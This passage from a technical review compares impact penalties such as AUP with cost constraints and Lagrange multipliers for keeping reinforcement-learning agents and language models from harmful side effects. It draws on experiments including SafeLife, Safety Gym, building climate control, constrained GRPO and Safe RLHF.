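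In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a set of larger grid games in which patterns of living cells grow and die by simple rules. The agent earned reward for creating or removing cells of certain colours, and the side effect was damage to green patterns that the reward ignored. The researchers raised $w$ steadily from 0.001 to 0.1 during training, and also tried final values of 0.5, 1 and 5. At 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. These values of $w$ aren't comparable with the 0.67 used earlier, because this version of the formula doesn't divide by the total value of the auxiliary goals.

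In one study, the settings were tuned on only one of four tasks and then used on all four. On the task used for tuning, the penalised agent's side-effect score was 28% of an unpenalised agent's. On the other three it was 39%, 63% and about 75%. The penalty weight may not fully explain these differences, because the tasks also differed in many ways.

### When the useful range is narrow or missing

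Two years before the AUP experiments, Armstrong and Levinstein warned against lowering the weight $w$ step by step. A designer might lower $w$ a million times while the system does nothing, and the next step might lead straight to dangerous behaviour, because nothing guarantees a wide safe zone between the two.

This can happen with the delivery robot. The corridor earns 4 points with a deviation of 3, the detour earns 2 points with a deviation of 1, and staying in the mailroom earns nothing. The detour beats the corridor when $w$ is above 1 and beats staying put when $w$ is below 2, so the useful range is between 1 and 2. None of the eight values that Krakovna and colleagues searched is in this range. If the detour took nine moves instead of eight, it would earn only 1 point, and no value of $w$ would make it the best option.

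| Weight $w$ | Eight-move detour | Nine-move detour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Corridor | Corridor |
| 1.25 | Detour | Corridor |
| 1.5 | Detour | Stay put |
| 2.5 | Stay put | Stay put |

With the eight-move detour, a designer who lowers $w$ from 2.5 to 0.5 in one step misses the useful range. Lindner and colleagues point out that any fixed step size can miss the useful range, and that other common tuning procedures have the same weakness. Smaller steps would help here, but no weight makes the robot take the nine-move detour. As $w$ falls, the robot stays put until $w$ reaches 4/3 and then takes the corridor.

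The rule of lowering $w$ until the robot is effective gives the worst result in this case, because the first weight at which the robot delivers a parcel is also a weight at which it breaks vases. If the designer hasn't thought of the vases, the trial looks like a success.

An empty range is more likely in chaotic environments, where small disturbances grow into large differences, because almost any action leads to a future very unlike the one in which the agent did nothing. Suppose the robot's movements stir the air and eventually change the weather, which adds 1,000 to the deviation on either route. The corridor now has a deviation of 1,003 and the eight-move detour has 1,001. The robot won't move unless $w$ is below about 0.004. At weights that low, the corridor's extra deviation of 2 lowers the robot's score by less than a hundredth of a point, so it takes the corridor for the 2 extra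 points of reward.

Lindner and colleagues consider this a serious problem only when ordinary actions, such as moving, have chaotic effects. If only unusual actions such as firing a weapon have them, a strong penalty on those actions doesn't interfere with normal work. They also expect the problem to grow as agents get better at predicting consequences, because a better model of the world reveals more of the differences an action makes. A less detailed description of the world would hide some of these differences, but not one as large as a storm. They suggest comparing the probabilities of future states instead of two particular futures. The weather is unpredictable whether or not the robot moves, so its movements may barely change the chance of rain next month. In 2021 they knew of no method that compared probabilities in this way.

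Armstrong and Levinstein suspect that some tasks have no safe penalty weight. If people can tell that an AI system has done something, they may report and discuss it, and the discussion could affect economic policy or the future development of AI. A system that can foresee such consequences would have to choose between doing nothing and having a large impact.

An alternative is to leave the penalty weight high and exempt the effect that the designer wants. Designers can't list every harm, but they usually know what they want the system to achieve. In one example, a system recommends one stock out of a thousand, and its owners announce a year later whether that stock did best. The penalty compares only worlds in which they announce that it did. A random choice would have led to the same announcement one time in a thousand, so the system can give excellent advice without being penalised for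 the success. The penalty still discourages other effects on the world, but it no longer makes the exempted output itself safe.

The review *Low impact agency* (2023) similarly describes turning the penalty into a satisfactory constraint as an open problem, even with a correct measure of impact. It compares choosing the penalty weight to an investor's choice between return and risk, where the first step is to rule out any option that another option beats on both counts.

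### Choosing an outcome instead of a trade-off

Ray and colleagues base their case for constraints on the difficulty of choosing a penalty weight. Designers have no formula for converting a safety requirement into the right weight, and they can't check a weight before training. If the weight is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Even if a fixed weight produces a safe final policy, it does not ensure that the agent meets the requirement during training.

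OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the post announcing the benchmark, explains the alternative with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. With a fixed fine, the car may earn more by driving recklessly and paying. With a constraint, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and training adjusts the fine until the car meets it. If fares rise, a fixed fine would have to rise too, like the weight in the route example, but the collision limit can stay the same.

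Lindner and colleagues note that a designer can also treat a fixed weight as the Lagrange multiplier of some implied constraint, and so use the weight to express that constraint. But the designer would need to know which weight corresponds to which limit, and Ray and colleagues say this correspondence can't be checked in advance.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, extend the argument to deep learning in general. They argue that non-negotiable requirements should be imposed as constraints. In one example, the designer wants a neural network with at least half of its parameters equal to zero. Finding a fixed penalty weight that met this target took seven complete training runs, two to find weights on either side of the target and five to narrow the gap. A constrained method can reach the target in one run.

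A second experiment measured how sensitive each approach is to its settings. A classifier had to give one of two classes an average probability of at least 70%. The researchers tried 20 penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude, and none came close to 70%. A weight of 1 gave 54%, and the next weight, about 2.15, gave at least 75%. They also used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for a Lagrange multiplier, and 15 of them reached the target. The five smallest failed because the multiplier grew too slowly. At the target, the Lagrangian classifier was 84% accurate, compared with 74% for the closest penalised classifier that met the requirement.

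Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search between 1 and 2.15 might find a suitable weight. But they argue that a bad weight changes the problem the training algorithm solves, whereas a bad step size makes training slow or unstable. Using the multiplier added about 5% to the computation in this experiment and under 2% in the one with the sparse network.

Searching for penalty weights by hand also takes more training runs with each added requirement, because the designer has to choose the weights together. Testing every combination of eight candidate values for each of three harms takes 512 runs. If the designer instead sets a limit on each harm, the algorithm adjusts the three multipliers automatically.

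These experiments used classifiers, and part of the argument is weaker for reinforcement learning. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a weighted sum can miss the best constrained solution, however finely the designer searches over the weights. If an agent can randomise between policies, there is no duality gap under suitable conditions, so the remaining difficulty is that policies tie at the right weight. However, an agent can measure its cost only from noisy batches of experience, and its multiplier tends to oscillate, so a robot may have fewer good step sizes than the 15 out of 20 found for classifiers.

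The last part of their argument is about accountability and applies to any kind of training. If a company raises a limit from 10 unsafe outputs to 20, anyone who reads the specification can see that it has relaxed the requirement. If it lowers a penalty weight from 3 to 2, the effect may be the same, but the change looks like routine tuning. An auditor can also check the trained system against a stated limit.

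Ramirez and colleagues recommend constraints in some cases, but consider a penalty more natural for a preference or for a proxy without a clear threshold. AUP's measure of impact is such a proxy. A designer can say how many broken vases are too many, but would struggle to say how large a change in the value of 30 random goals is too large. By their rule, the case for a limit is therefore much stronger for a named cost, such as broken vases, than for general impact.

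### Where the limit comes from

A designer who uses a constraint still has to choose the cost limit $d$. Ray and colleagues used $d = 25$ for every robot and task in Safety Gym without giving a reason. Later comparisons, including CRAX and the tests of CSPO, also used 25. This makes results easier to compare across papers, but it doesn't show that 25 is an acceptable amount of harm.

The same limit is also much stricter in some environments than in others. The table gives Ray and colleagues' results on Safety Gym's two constrained levels, as a share of unconstrained PPO's return.

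| Algorithm | Return at level 1 | Return at level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.509 | 0.153 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.354 | 0.126 |

Both algorithms came close to the limit at both levels, but they gave up far more reward at level 2, where the dangers are denser. The same limit can reduce return by half in one environment and by 85% in another. It still specifies the same amount of harm, but a designer who doesn't know the environment can't tell how much reward the agent will lose by meeting it.

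A single limit can also involve trade-offs between kinds of cost. In Ray and colleagues' combined cost, a step inside a hazard counts as much as a collision with a moving object. A designer who considers collisions ten times worse needs to weight them by 10 in the cost function or give them a separate limit. Separate limits are possible in Safety Gym because it reports each kind of cost separately.

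Ray and colleagues' idea that a harm has a natural limit, below which further reduction no longer matters, is plausible for many physical quantities. A floor that can carry 500 kilograms is no safer under 200 than under 300. But in a typical benchmark, such a threshold is part of the cost function and doesn't determine $d$. Suppose a robot is safe at speeds below one metre per second, and the designer sets the cost to 1 at every step when it goes faster. The physics determines the safe speed, but $d$ is the number of speeding steps allowed, and the physics gives no reason to set it to 25.

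Other harms have no such point above zero. The second broken vase is about as bad as the first, and every injury to a person matters. A designer who allows one collision per 10,000 trips presumably does so because fewer collisions would mean slower or fewer trips. That limit is a trade-off between safety and the task, even though the designer states it as an outcome. Someone still has to choose the trade-off, but the constraint makes the choice explicit and protects it from changes in the reward.

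Training can help inform this decision, because the final value of the multiplier estimates the shadow price of the limit. If the multiplier settles at zero, the agent is within its limit without giving up any reward, and the designer can probably tighten the limit a little without reducing reward. If it settles at a high value, the designer can ask whether the last unit of safety is worth the reward given up for it.

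A limit can also be impossible to meet. In an environment with moving objects, for example, something may hit the robot even if the robot stands still. Suppose the lowest achievable average cost is 30 and the designer sets $d = 25$. Every batch exceeds the limit by at least 5. With a step size of 0.05, the multiplier rises by at least 0.25 after each batch, so it reaches at least 100 after 400 batches and keeps rising. By then the task reward has almost no influence on the agent. Ramirez and colleagues suggest treating a multiplier that keeps growing as a warning that the agent may be unable to meet the constraint.

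Methods that promise safety during training need a feasible limit from the start. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the designer already knows at least one policy with an expected cost of at most $d$, perhaps from a simulator or human demonstrations. The agent starts with such policies and learns a model of its environment that includes the uncertainty of each prediction. To check whether a new policy is safe, it takes the highest cost that any plausible model predicts for a policy it already considers safe, adds a margin for how differently the new policy behaves, and accepts the new policy only if the total is at most $d$. During the first phase of training, the agent seeks out the situations it is least certain about, because reducing this uncertainty lets it accept more policies.

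This assumption sets a practical lower bound on $d$. If the safest known way of doing the task has an expected cost of 30, the method can't start with a limit of 25. The designer has to find a safer starting policy or accept a higher limit. A policy that does nothing may qualify, but exploration then starts further from a useful policy.

### Calculating and adjusting the numbers automatically

Some recent work calculates the penalty weight instead of searching for it. The guarantee for P3O's exact penalty depends on a multiplier whose size the designer doesn't know. Ni, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control*, derive explicit bounds for a narrower class of problems. Their agents have to reach a target using as little time or fuel as possible, without violating a constraint such as a ban on collisions. An episode ends when the agents arrive,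 violate the constraint or run out of time.

Suppose that arriving is worth 10 points and that the most expensive safe trip burns 40 units of fuel. The theorem then has two main conditions:

- The penalty for a collision has to be more than 10 points.
- The charge for fuel has to be less than 10/40, or 0.25 points per unit.

Under the first condition, any collision leaves the agents with a negative score, even if they reach the target at the same moment. Under the second, every safe arrival earns a positive score, because even 40 units of fuel subtract less than 10 points. The best policy is therefore the safe one that uses the least fuel.

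To find the figure of 40, the designer needs a safe policy to measure. Ni and colleagues get one by first training the agents on two easier problems, one where they only have to arrive quickly and one where they have to arrive quickly and safely. The policies from these problems also serve as a starting point for learning, because the theorem rules out the extra reward for getting closer to the target that would normally help. In a simulated environment with several agents, this design satisfied the constraints more often than either the environment's original reward or weights that didn't follow the theorem. The proof assumes that movement is deterministic, and the designer has to be able to recognise a violation when it happens.

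The designer can also choose the weight based on how much excess they will tolerate. With a penalty on the square of the excess, the delivery robot in the earlier route example exceeds its limit by $1/(2w)$ vases, so a tolerance of 0.01 vases requires $w = 50$. Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, study this kind of penalty for agents that aim to explore as widely as possible within a constraint. They give a rule for choosing the weight and prove that, in environments with finitely many states, the final policy can come within any chosen error of both the best possible exploration and the limit. In their gridworld tests, performance didn't depend strongly on the exact weight.

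The penalty coefficient and the cost limit can both change during training. In SafeLife, for example, the penalty weight rises. A designer can also start with a loose cost limit and tighten it as the agent improves, so that the agent can learn the task before the constraint becomes demanding. Ni and colleagues note that such schedules reduce the instability that large penalties cause, but don't determine how large the penalty needs to be. The agent also does more harm early in training, which matters if it is training outside a simulator.

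*Meta-gradient* methods adjust settings such as the multiplier's step size while the agent learns. The algorithm estimates how a small change in the setting would affect the agent's results after its next update, then adjusts the setting to improve them. These methods can replace much of the manual tuning, but they can't choose the cost limit $d$, because whether a result is an improvement depends on how much harm is acceptable.

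*Conformal decision theory* continues the adjustment after training. The designer chooses a target rate of bad outcomes, $\epsilon$, and the system changes its level of caution after each outcome it observes. If a penalty weight controls the caution, the rule is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta\,(h_t - \epsilon)$$

where $h_t$ is 1 if trip $t$ ended badly and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ is the step size. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\eta = 0.1$, a bad trip raises $w$ by 0.099 and a good trip lowers it by 0.001. It takes 99 good trips to cancel one bad one.

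Adding up these changes over $T$ trips gives the average rate of bad outcomes:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t = \epsilon + \frac{w_{T+1} - w_1}{\eta\,T}$$

If $w$ starts at 0 and never rises above 5, the rate of bad outcomes over 10,000 trips is at most 0.01 + 5/1,000, or 1.5%. Over 100,000 trips it is at most 1.05%. These limits hold even if the robot's predictions are inaccurate or the building changes, but some weight must be high enough to bring the rate down to the target, since otherwise $w$ would keep rising.

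The rule has the same form as the update for a Lagrange multiplier, but it responds to individual outcomes during deployment instead of averages from training. The robot therefore needs a policy that can act on any value of $w$ without retraining. It also needs someone or something to report each bad outcome. If nobody checks the vases, every trip through the corridor counts as good, so the robot becomes slightly less cautious even after breaking one.

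## Do penalties and constraints produce the same behaviour on the same task?

A planner that solves each decision exactly behaves almost identically under a constraint and under a penalty with a large enough weight. Policies learned by trial and error often behave differently under the two, even when both problems have the same optimum. The experiments in this section apply a penalty and a constraint to the same specific requirement, such as keeping rooms at a comfortable temperature. None of them tests a general impact measure such as AUP.

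### Heating and cooling buildings with a planner

The most direct comparison is in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues, November 2026). The study used the Smart Buildings Challenge, a competition in which one controller runs the heating, ventilation and air conditioning of commercial buildings it has never seen. The controller chooses new settings every five minutes. Its score is a weighted sum of comfort loss (0.6), energy cost (0.2) and carbon emissions (0.2), and lower is better.

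The requirement is that every zone of a building stays within its comfort band, a range of acceptable temperatures. The planner uses a model of the building to predict the temperatures that each possible action would produce five minutes later. Its two versions share the same model and search method, and solve these problems:

$$\text{Penalty:}\quad \min_{a}\; \kappa(a) + w\sum_i v_i(a)$$

$$\text{Constraint:}\quad \min_{a}\; \kappa(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad v_i(a) = 0 \text{ for every zone } i$$

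Here $\kappa(a)$ is the predicted energy and carbon cost of action $a$, and $v_i(a)$ is how many degrees outside its band zone $i$ would be. The weight $w$ is in watts per degree, so at $w = 10{,}000$ one degree of discomfort in one zone counts as much as 10,000 watts. The constraint applies at every step, unlike the average limit in a CMDP. If no action can satisfy it, for example while a cold building warms up, the constrained planner minimises discomfort first and cost second.

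Chen and colleagues ran both versions in 30 training scenarios and in 48 other buildings. The table gives the average score per step in thousandths, with the part due to comfort loss in brackets.

| Planner | Training scenarios | Unseen buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint | 8.50 (0.16) | 11.06 (0.59) |
| Penalty, $w = 100{,}000$ | 8.50 (0.16) | 11.06 (0.59) |
| Penalty, $w = 10{,}000$ | 8.48 (0.16) | 11.49 (1.10) |
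| Penalty, $w = 3{,}000$ | 9.14 (1.04) | 52.97 (44.75) |
| Penalty, $w = 1{,}000$ | 142.2 (137.5) | 630.9 (629.0) |

At the highest weight, the penalty gave the same results as the constraint in both sets of buildings. The theory of exact penalties predicts this when the weight is above the shadow price. At lower weights, the planner saved energy by letting rooms become uncomfortable.

A designer who tuned the weight on the training scenarios would choose 10,000, which scored slightly better than the constraint there. On the unseen buildings, that weight scored 3.9% worse, because the shadow price of comfort varies with the building and the climate. The score was more than 1% worse in only 6 of the 48 buildings, and it was 11.6% worse in Phoenix but unchanged in Atlanta, Denver and Singapore. On the competition's hidden test buildings, the same weight did as well as the constraint (0.01184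 against 0.01185), so a tuned weight can transfer to new buildings, but the designer can't rely on it.

A very large penalty weight avoids this problem, but the planner then behaves as if it had a constraint. Unlike a learning algorithm, the planner can use such a weight without difficulty because it solves each small problem exactly.

### When the penalty was better

The constraint did well partly because the competition's score weights comfort heavily. To estimate the shadow price in the units of the score, Chen and colleagues compared the planner's results in the training scenarios at weights of 10,000 and 3,000. At the lower weight, unweighted comfort loss rose by 1.47 thousandths, and the weighted cost of energy and carbon fell by 0.22. Each unit of lost comfort therefore reduced cost by about 0.15 units. The score's penalty for that unit is 0.6, about four times as much, so the reduction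 isn't worthwhile.

Chen and colleagues rescored the same runs with smaller comfort weights and found that the penalty could beat the constraint. The penalty with $w = 3{,}000$ won by 1.8% at a comfort weight of 0.06, and the penalty with $w = 1{,}000$ won by 28% at 0.006. The constrained planner keeps rooms comfortable whenever it can, even when the designer would rather save the energy.

The choice between a penalty and a constraint depends on whether the designer would accept meeting only part of the requirement. If so, a penalty whose weight matches the designer's real preference works better, and a strict constraint wastes resources. If the requirement is worth more than the resources needed to meet it, a constraint gives the same result as a well-chosen weight, and the designer doesn't have to find that weight.

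### The same buildings with learned policies

Chen and colleagues then trained a neural network with PPO to choose the airflow and heating in each zone. The network and the length of training were the same in all three versions, which differed in how the comfort requirement entered:

- **Fixed penalty:** The reward is the competition's score with its sign reversed, so comfort loss always has a weight of 0.6.
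- **Lagrangian:** A multiplier scales the comfort term. It starts at 1, which gives the competition's weighting, and rises while average comfort loss is above a limit.
- **Projection:** Before each action takes effect, the software replaces it with the nearest action that the building model predicts will keep the zone within its band.

The table shows the total loss on four held-out scenarios as training continued, with comfort loss in brackets. All figures are in thousandths, and lower is better. The first two rows are averages of three runs, and the last two are averages of two separate, longer runs.

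| Training steps | Fixed penalty | Lagrangian | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 92.3 (21.9) | 93.2 (21.3) | 61.4 (0.14) |
| 400,000 | 49.9 (5.7) | 46.6 (2.2) | 43.7 (0.10) |
| 1.2 million | 48.7 (10.1) | 37.8 (0.6) | 40.0 (0.12) |
| 3 million | 47.1 (21.2) | 28.0 (1.6) | 57.2 (0.13) |

The projected policy kept the rooms comfortable from the beginning, when the other two policies had about 150 times its comfort loss. The Lagrangian policy caught up in total loss after about 1.2 million steps and finished with the lowest. By then the projected policy was using much more energy than before, although its comfort loss had barely changed. The policy trained with the fixed penalty never learned to meet the requirement.

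The Lagrangian policy had the best score but exceeded its limit on comfort loss. The limit was 0.3 on the table's scale, and the policy's comfort loss was 1.6 on the held-out scenarios. A designer who cares most about the total score would choose the Lagrangian policy, or projection if the rooms need to stay within their bands.

The exact figures are uncertain because each version had only two long runs. The final losses of the two Lagrangian runs were 21 and 35. None of the learned policies performed nearly as well as the planner. On the hidden test buildings, the Lagrangian policy from 1.2 million steps had a loss of 0.0354, about three times the planner's.

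### Why a shared optimum was not enough

The competition's comfort weight is about four times the shadow price, so the best policy under the fixed penalty also keeps the rooms comfortable, but training didn't find that policy. Chen and colleagues suspect that the learning signal was too weak. All the zones in a building share one reward at each step, so if one room overheats, its penalty is mixed with the results of every other decision. The multiplier amplified the penalty, rising from 1 to between 19 and 30 in the first 400,000 steps, and to 50 and 61 by the end of the two long runs.

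The multiplier kept rising because the policy almost never met the limit during training, except when the simulated building was nearly empty. In practice, the Lagrangian method worked as a steadily growing penalty. A fixed penalty 50 times as large would have had much the same optimum and might have trained just as well. The experiment tested just one fixed weight, the competition's own, so it shows only that this weight was a poor training signal.

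The cause of the projected policy's decline is unconfirmed. One possibility is that PPO credits the action the network proposed, while the building receives the corrected one. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2026) analyse this mismatch, which they call *action aliasing*, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. Suppose a room needs at least 30% airflow to stay within its band. If the network proposes 10% or 25%, the software changes either to 30% and the reward is the same, so the network gets no information that 25% was closer.

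A common remedy is to subtract a penalty for each correction, usually $w$ times the squared distance between the proposed and corrected actions. With $w = 1$ and a corrected airflow of 30%, the penalty is $0.2^2 = 0.04$ for proposing 10% and $0.05^2 = 0.0025$ for proposing 25%, so the network can learn to propose safe actions itself. Markgraf and colleagues tested this on four control tasks with A2C, an algorithm that, like PPO, learns a randomised policy. At the best of four weights, the penalty greatly improved results on two balancing tasks, slightly improved them on an energy-management task, and made them slightly worse on a navigation task.

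Action aliasing is present from the first step of training, so it doesn't explain why the building policy began to worsen only after about 1.3 million steps. But the remedy shows that a strict constraint on actions may still need a penalty during training, whose weight the designer has to tune. In the pendulum balancing task, too large a weight significantly worsened the results.

Projection also needs a model that can predict which actions meet the requirement. The building model could do this for the temperature five minutes ahead. If the requirement depends on distant or random events, the set of safe actions may be impossible to calculate exactly.

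### When a limit prevents the agent from learning the task

The Lagrangian method can also do worse than a fixed penalty. Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, trained a small simulated wheeled robot to reach a series of goals without a map. The robot could drive through obstacles, but each collision added to its cost. The researchers set the Lagrangian method's cost limit to the average cost under a fixed penalty, then tested the best policies in an unfamiliar arena.

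| Method | Goals reached | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no penalty | 10.0 | 52.0 |
| PPO, fixed penalty on collisions | 6.4 | 25.5 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.5 | 18.2 |
| PPO, penalty based on safety rules | 7.7 | 17.9 |

The last method did best overall, but it used information that the Lagrangian method didn't have. The researchers wrote rules such as "do not drive forward when an obstacle is close in front". At each risky step, the algorithm sampled similar situations and penalised the robot according to how often its policy would break the rule in them, so the robot could learn that an area was dangerous after fewer collisions. The comparison between the fixed collision penalty and PPO-Lagrangian is fairer because both used the same cost signal. The fixed penalty led to more than twice as many goals as PPO-Lagrangian, but about 40% more cost.

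Marchesini and colleagues argue that constraints restrict exploration and can trap an agent in a poor policy. An earlier experiment in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021) shows how this happens with several constraints. A video-game character had to reach a goal while satisfying up to five constraints on its behaviour, each with its own limit and multiplier.

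The agent learned the task when it had to follow only one of the five rules, whichever one it was. When it had to follow all five, it learned to obey them but never reached the goal. It had found a trivial behaviour that met every limit, and any move towards the goal would have temporarily broken one of them. Roy and colleagues solved this by adding another constraint, requiring the agent to reach the goal in 99% of episodes. While the agent fell short of that target, the new constraint's multiplier rose, which gave the agent a reason to leave the trivial behaviour. Training was fastest when this multiplier also increased the weight on the ordinary reward, which the agent earns for partial progress towards the goal.

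### Setting several weights at once

Roy and colleagues turned to constraints because fixed weights had failed even with fewer rules. In their test, the character had to look at a marker 90% of the time, stay off lava 99% of the time and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time. They tried seven weights for each rule, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward, and trained a new agent for every combination.

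| Rules | Agents trained | Agents that obeyed the rules and did the task well |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Many |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

None of the 343 runs produced a good policy, although together they used more than a billion training steps. A finer search might have found one, but it would have needed even more steps. The five-rule agents trained for 10 million steps each, compared with 3 million for each agent in the search, which somewhat favours the constraints, but the search still used far more training in total.

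Even one weight can be difficult to set. In *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) measured the trade-off between return and cost on eight safety tasks and found that the results were highly sensitive to the weight. But in the video-game test, the agent obeyed the marker rule at every weight, because looking at the marker hardly interferes with reaching the goal.

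### Constrained GRPO

The effect of the weights also depends on how the algorithm combines the signals. *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), a popular method for training language models, generates several answers to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. GRPO uses this normalised score as the advantage, which PPO estimates using a second neural network.

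Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, added cost limits and learned multipliers to GRPO. The designer states each limit as a rate, for example that at most 1% of runs may break a rule. The algorithm can combine reward and cost in two ways. With *scalarised rewards*, it combines the raw signals and then normalises the total:

$$A_i = \frac{S_i - \bar{S}}{\sigma_S}, \qquad S_i = \lambda_R R_i - \lambda_C C_i$$

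With *scalarised advantages*, it normalises each signal before combining them:

$$A_i = \lambda_R\,\frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R} - \lambda_C\,\frac{C_i - \bar{C}}{\sigma_C}$$

In both formulas, $R_i$ and $C_i$ are the reward and cost of answer $i$, a bar marks the group average, $\sigma$ is a standard deviation, and $\lambda_R$ and $\lambda_C$ are the weights. The first formula effectively multiplies each weight by the standard deviation of its signal. If the weights are 0.8 on reward and 0.2 on cost, and the standard deviations are 0.1 and 0.5, the products are 0.08 and 0.10. Cost then has more influence than reward, even though its weight is only a quarter as large. The standard deviations also vary between groups, so the balance shifts even when the weights stay the same.

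Girgis and colleagues first tested this in a gridworld with lava and a battery that runs down, with a 1% limit on each kind of violation. With scalarised rewards, the agent cut both violation rates almost to zero early in training, even though the multipliers were small. With scalarised advantages, the rates rose towards the limit. When the weights were fixed, scalarised rewards removed nearly all contact with lava even at a lava weight of 0.01, while scalarised advantages let the designer adjust the rate gradually.

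The main test used a small vision-language model (3 billion parameters) to plan a car's path over the next four seconds. The benchmark's score runs from 0 to 1 and drops to 0 for any scene where the car causes a collision, leaves the drivable area, goes the wrong way or ignores a traffic light. Girgis and colleagues required 99% compliance with the first three of these rules. The table gives the scores on real driving scenes. Before this training, the model scored 0.651.

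| Weights | Scalarised rewards | Scalarised advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed and equal | 0.445 | 0.490 |
| Fixed, tuned by hand | 0.463 | 0.623 |
| Learned multipliers | 0.743 | 0.774 |

All four versions with fixed weights made the model worse. It travelled further along its route but left the drivable area more often. With learned multipliers and scalarised advantages, the car stayed in the drivable area in 92.8% of scenes, up from 78.9% before training, and made slightly less progress. Unlike fixed weights, the multipliers changed during training. At first, most of the weight was on staying in the drivable area. After about 2,500 steps, weight shifted to avoiding collisions, which had become the bigger problem.

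The evidence for learned multipliers is fairly strong, because they outperformed fixed weights with both ways of combining the signals. PPO-Lagrangian also scored 0.737, so the gain isn't specific to GRPO. But the study included only two sets of fixed weights, and better ones may exist. The best policy also missed the 99% target for collisions and for staying in the drivable area.

A reward that copied the benchmark's own scoring rule also did badly, and training with it lowered the score to 0.612. The model got no reward if it broke any rule, so a path that broke one rule got the same reward as a path that broke three, and the model had little to learn from.

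Girgis and colleagues also trained language models on school mathematics problems. The reward favoured short answers, and the constraints covered correctness, format and whether the answer was a whole number. The comparison included GDPO, an earlier method that normalises each signal separately but doesn't use learned multipliers to enforce limits. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Model size (parameters) | GDPO | Constrained GRPO, scalarised rewards | Constrained GRPO, scalarised advantages | PPO-Lagrangian |
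|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 62.9% | 64.0% | 71.2% | 60.4% |
| 3 billion | 77.0% | 75.1% | 80.2% | 64.2% |
| 7 billion | 76.8% | 73.1% | 88.7% | 89.1% |

For the largest model, GDPO's answers were half as long as those from constrained GRPO with scalarised advantages, but they were correct less often. The versions with scalarised rewards also had learned multipliers, but did worse than GDPO at two of the three model sizes. A learned multiplier can't enforce a limit properly if the normalisation changes its effect.

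### Helpful and harmless language models

Researchers first used cost constraints to train chatbots in 2023. The standard method at the time, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), trained a reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgments and a cost model on the harmlessness judgments. They then used a Lagrange multiplier to maximise helpfulness under a limit on average cost.

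Alpaca-7B, a small model, gave harmful answers to 53% of the test prompts at the start and 2.5% after three rounds of training. This improvement can't be credited to the multiplier alone, because each round also used new human judgments, and from the second round the researchers added prompts that had exposed weaknesses in the model.

A separate test compared the multiplier with seven fixed weights on cost: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. The two lowest weights and the three highest improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but GPT-4, the judge, still rated the resulting models below the one trained with a multiplier. Dai and colleagues think this is because the multiplier can fall once the model is safe enough, which prevents too much emphasis on harmlessness during training. A better fixed weight might lie between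 the values they tested.

Under a limit on average cost, a very harmless answer to one person can offset a harmful answer to another, because the cost model gives harmless answers a negative cost and harmful answers a positive one. Dai and colleagues originally wanted every answer to meet the limit, but they limited the average instead because reinforcement learning couldn't easily enforce the stricter requirement.

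Later researchers kept the separate reward and cost but changed how the limit works. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method, including the multiplier, to models that handle images as well as text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model will meet its limit, and replaces the average constraint with one that must hold with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost as the model generates its answer.

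Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) went back to a fixed weight in one successor, *Certifiable Safe RLHF*. They kept the cost limit but replaced the multiplier with an exact penalty, which applies only when average cost is above the limit. They prove that a large enough weight keeps the excess below any chosen tolerance, but in their experiments they used a more moderate weight, chosen by testing several values.

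People compared the new model's answers with Safe RLHF's on 1,172 prompts, including attempts to trick the model into giving harmful answers. They judged the new model's answer more harmless on 677 prompts and less harmless on 455. They judged it more helpful on 602 and less helpful on 503. The rest were ties.

Pandit and colleagues also replaced the cost model, so these results don't show which change helped. The old cost model learned from both comparisons between answers and labels of "safe" or "unsafe". Even when both answers are harmless, a comparison raises the cost of the slightly worse one. Five answers to a prompt produce ten comparisons but only five labels, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels.

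The old cost model also reacted to alarming words. It rated an answer unsafe for advising a novelist to have a character call a locksmith. Out of 1,000 Safe RLHF answers, it classed 94 as safe. The new cost model classed 786 as safe, and human experts agreed with 714 of those ratings. A multiplier and a fixed weight will both keep penalising harmless answers if the cost signal is this faulty. The better cost model may therefore explain much of the improvement.

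## Which approach better prevents side effects that nobody anticipated?

An impact penalty can reduce harm that the designer never thought of, which a cost constraint can't do by itself. But impact penalties miss some harms and cause others, and designers can add costs to a constraint as they discover harms they left out.

### The argument about lists

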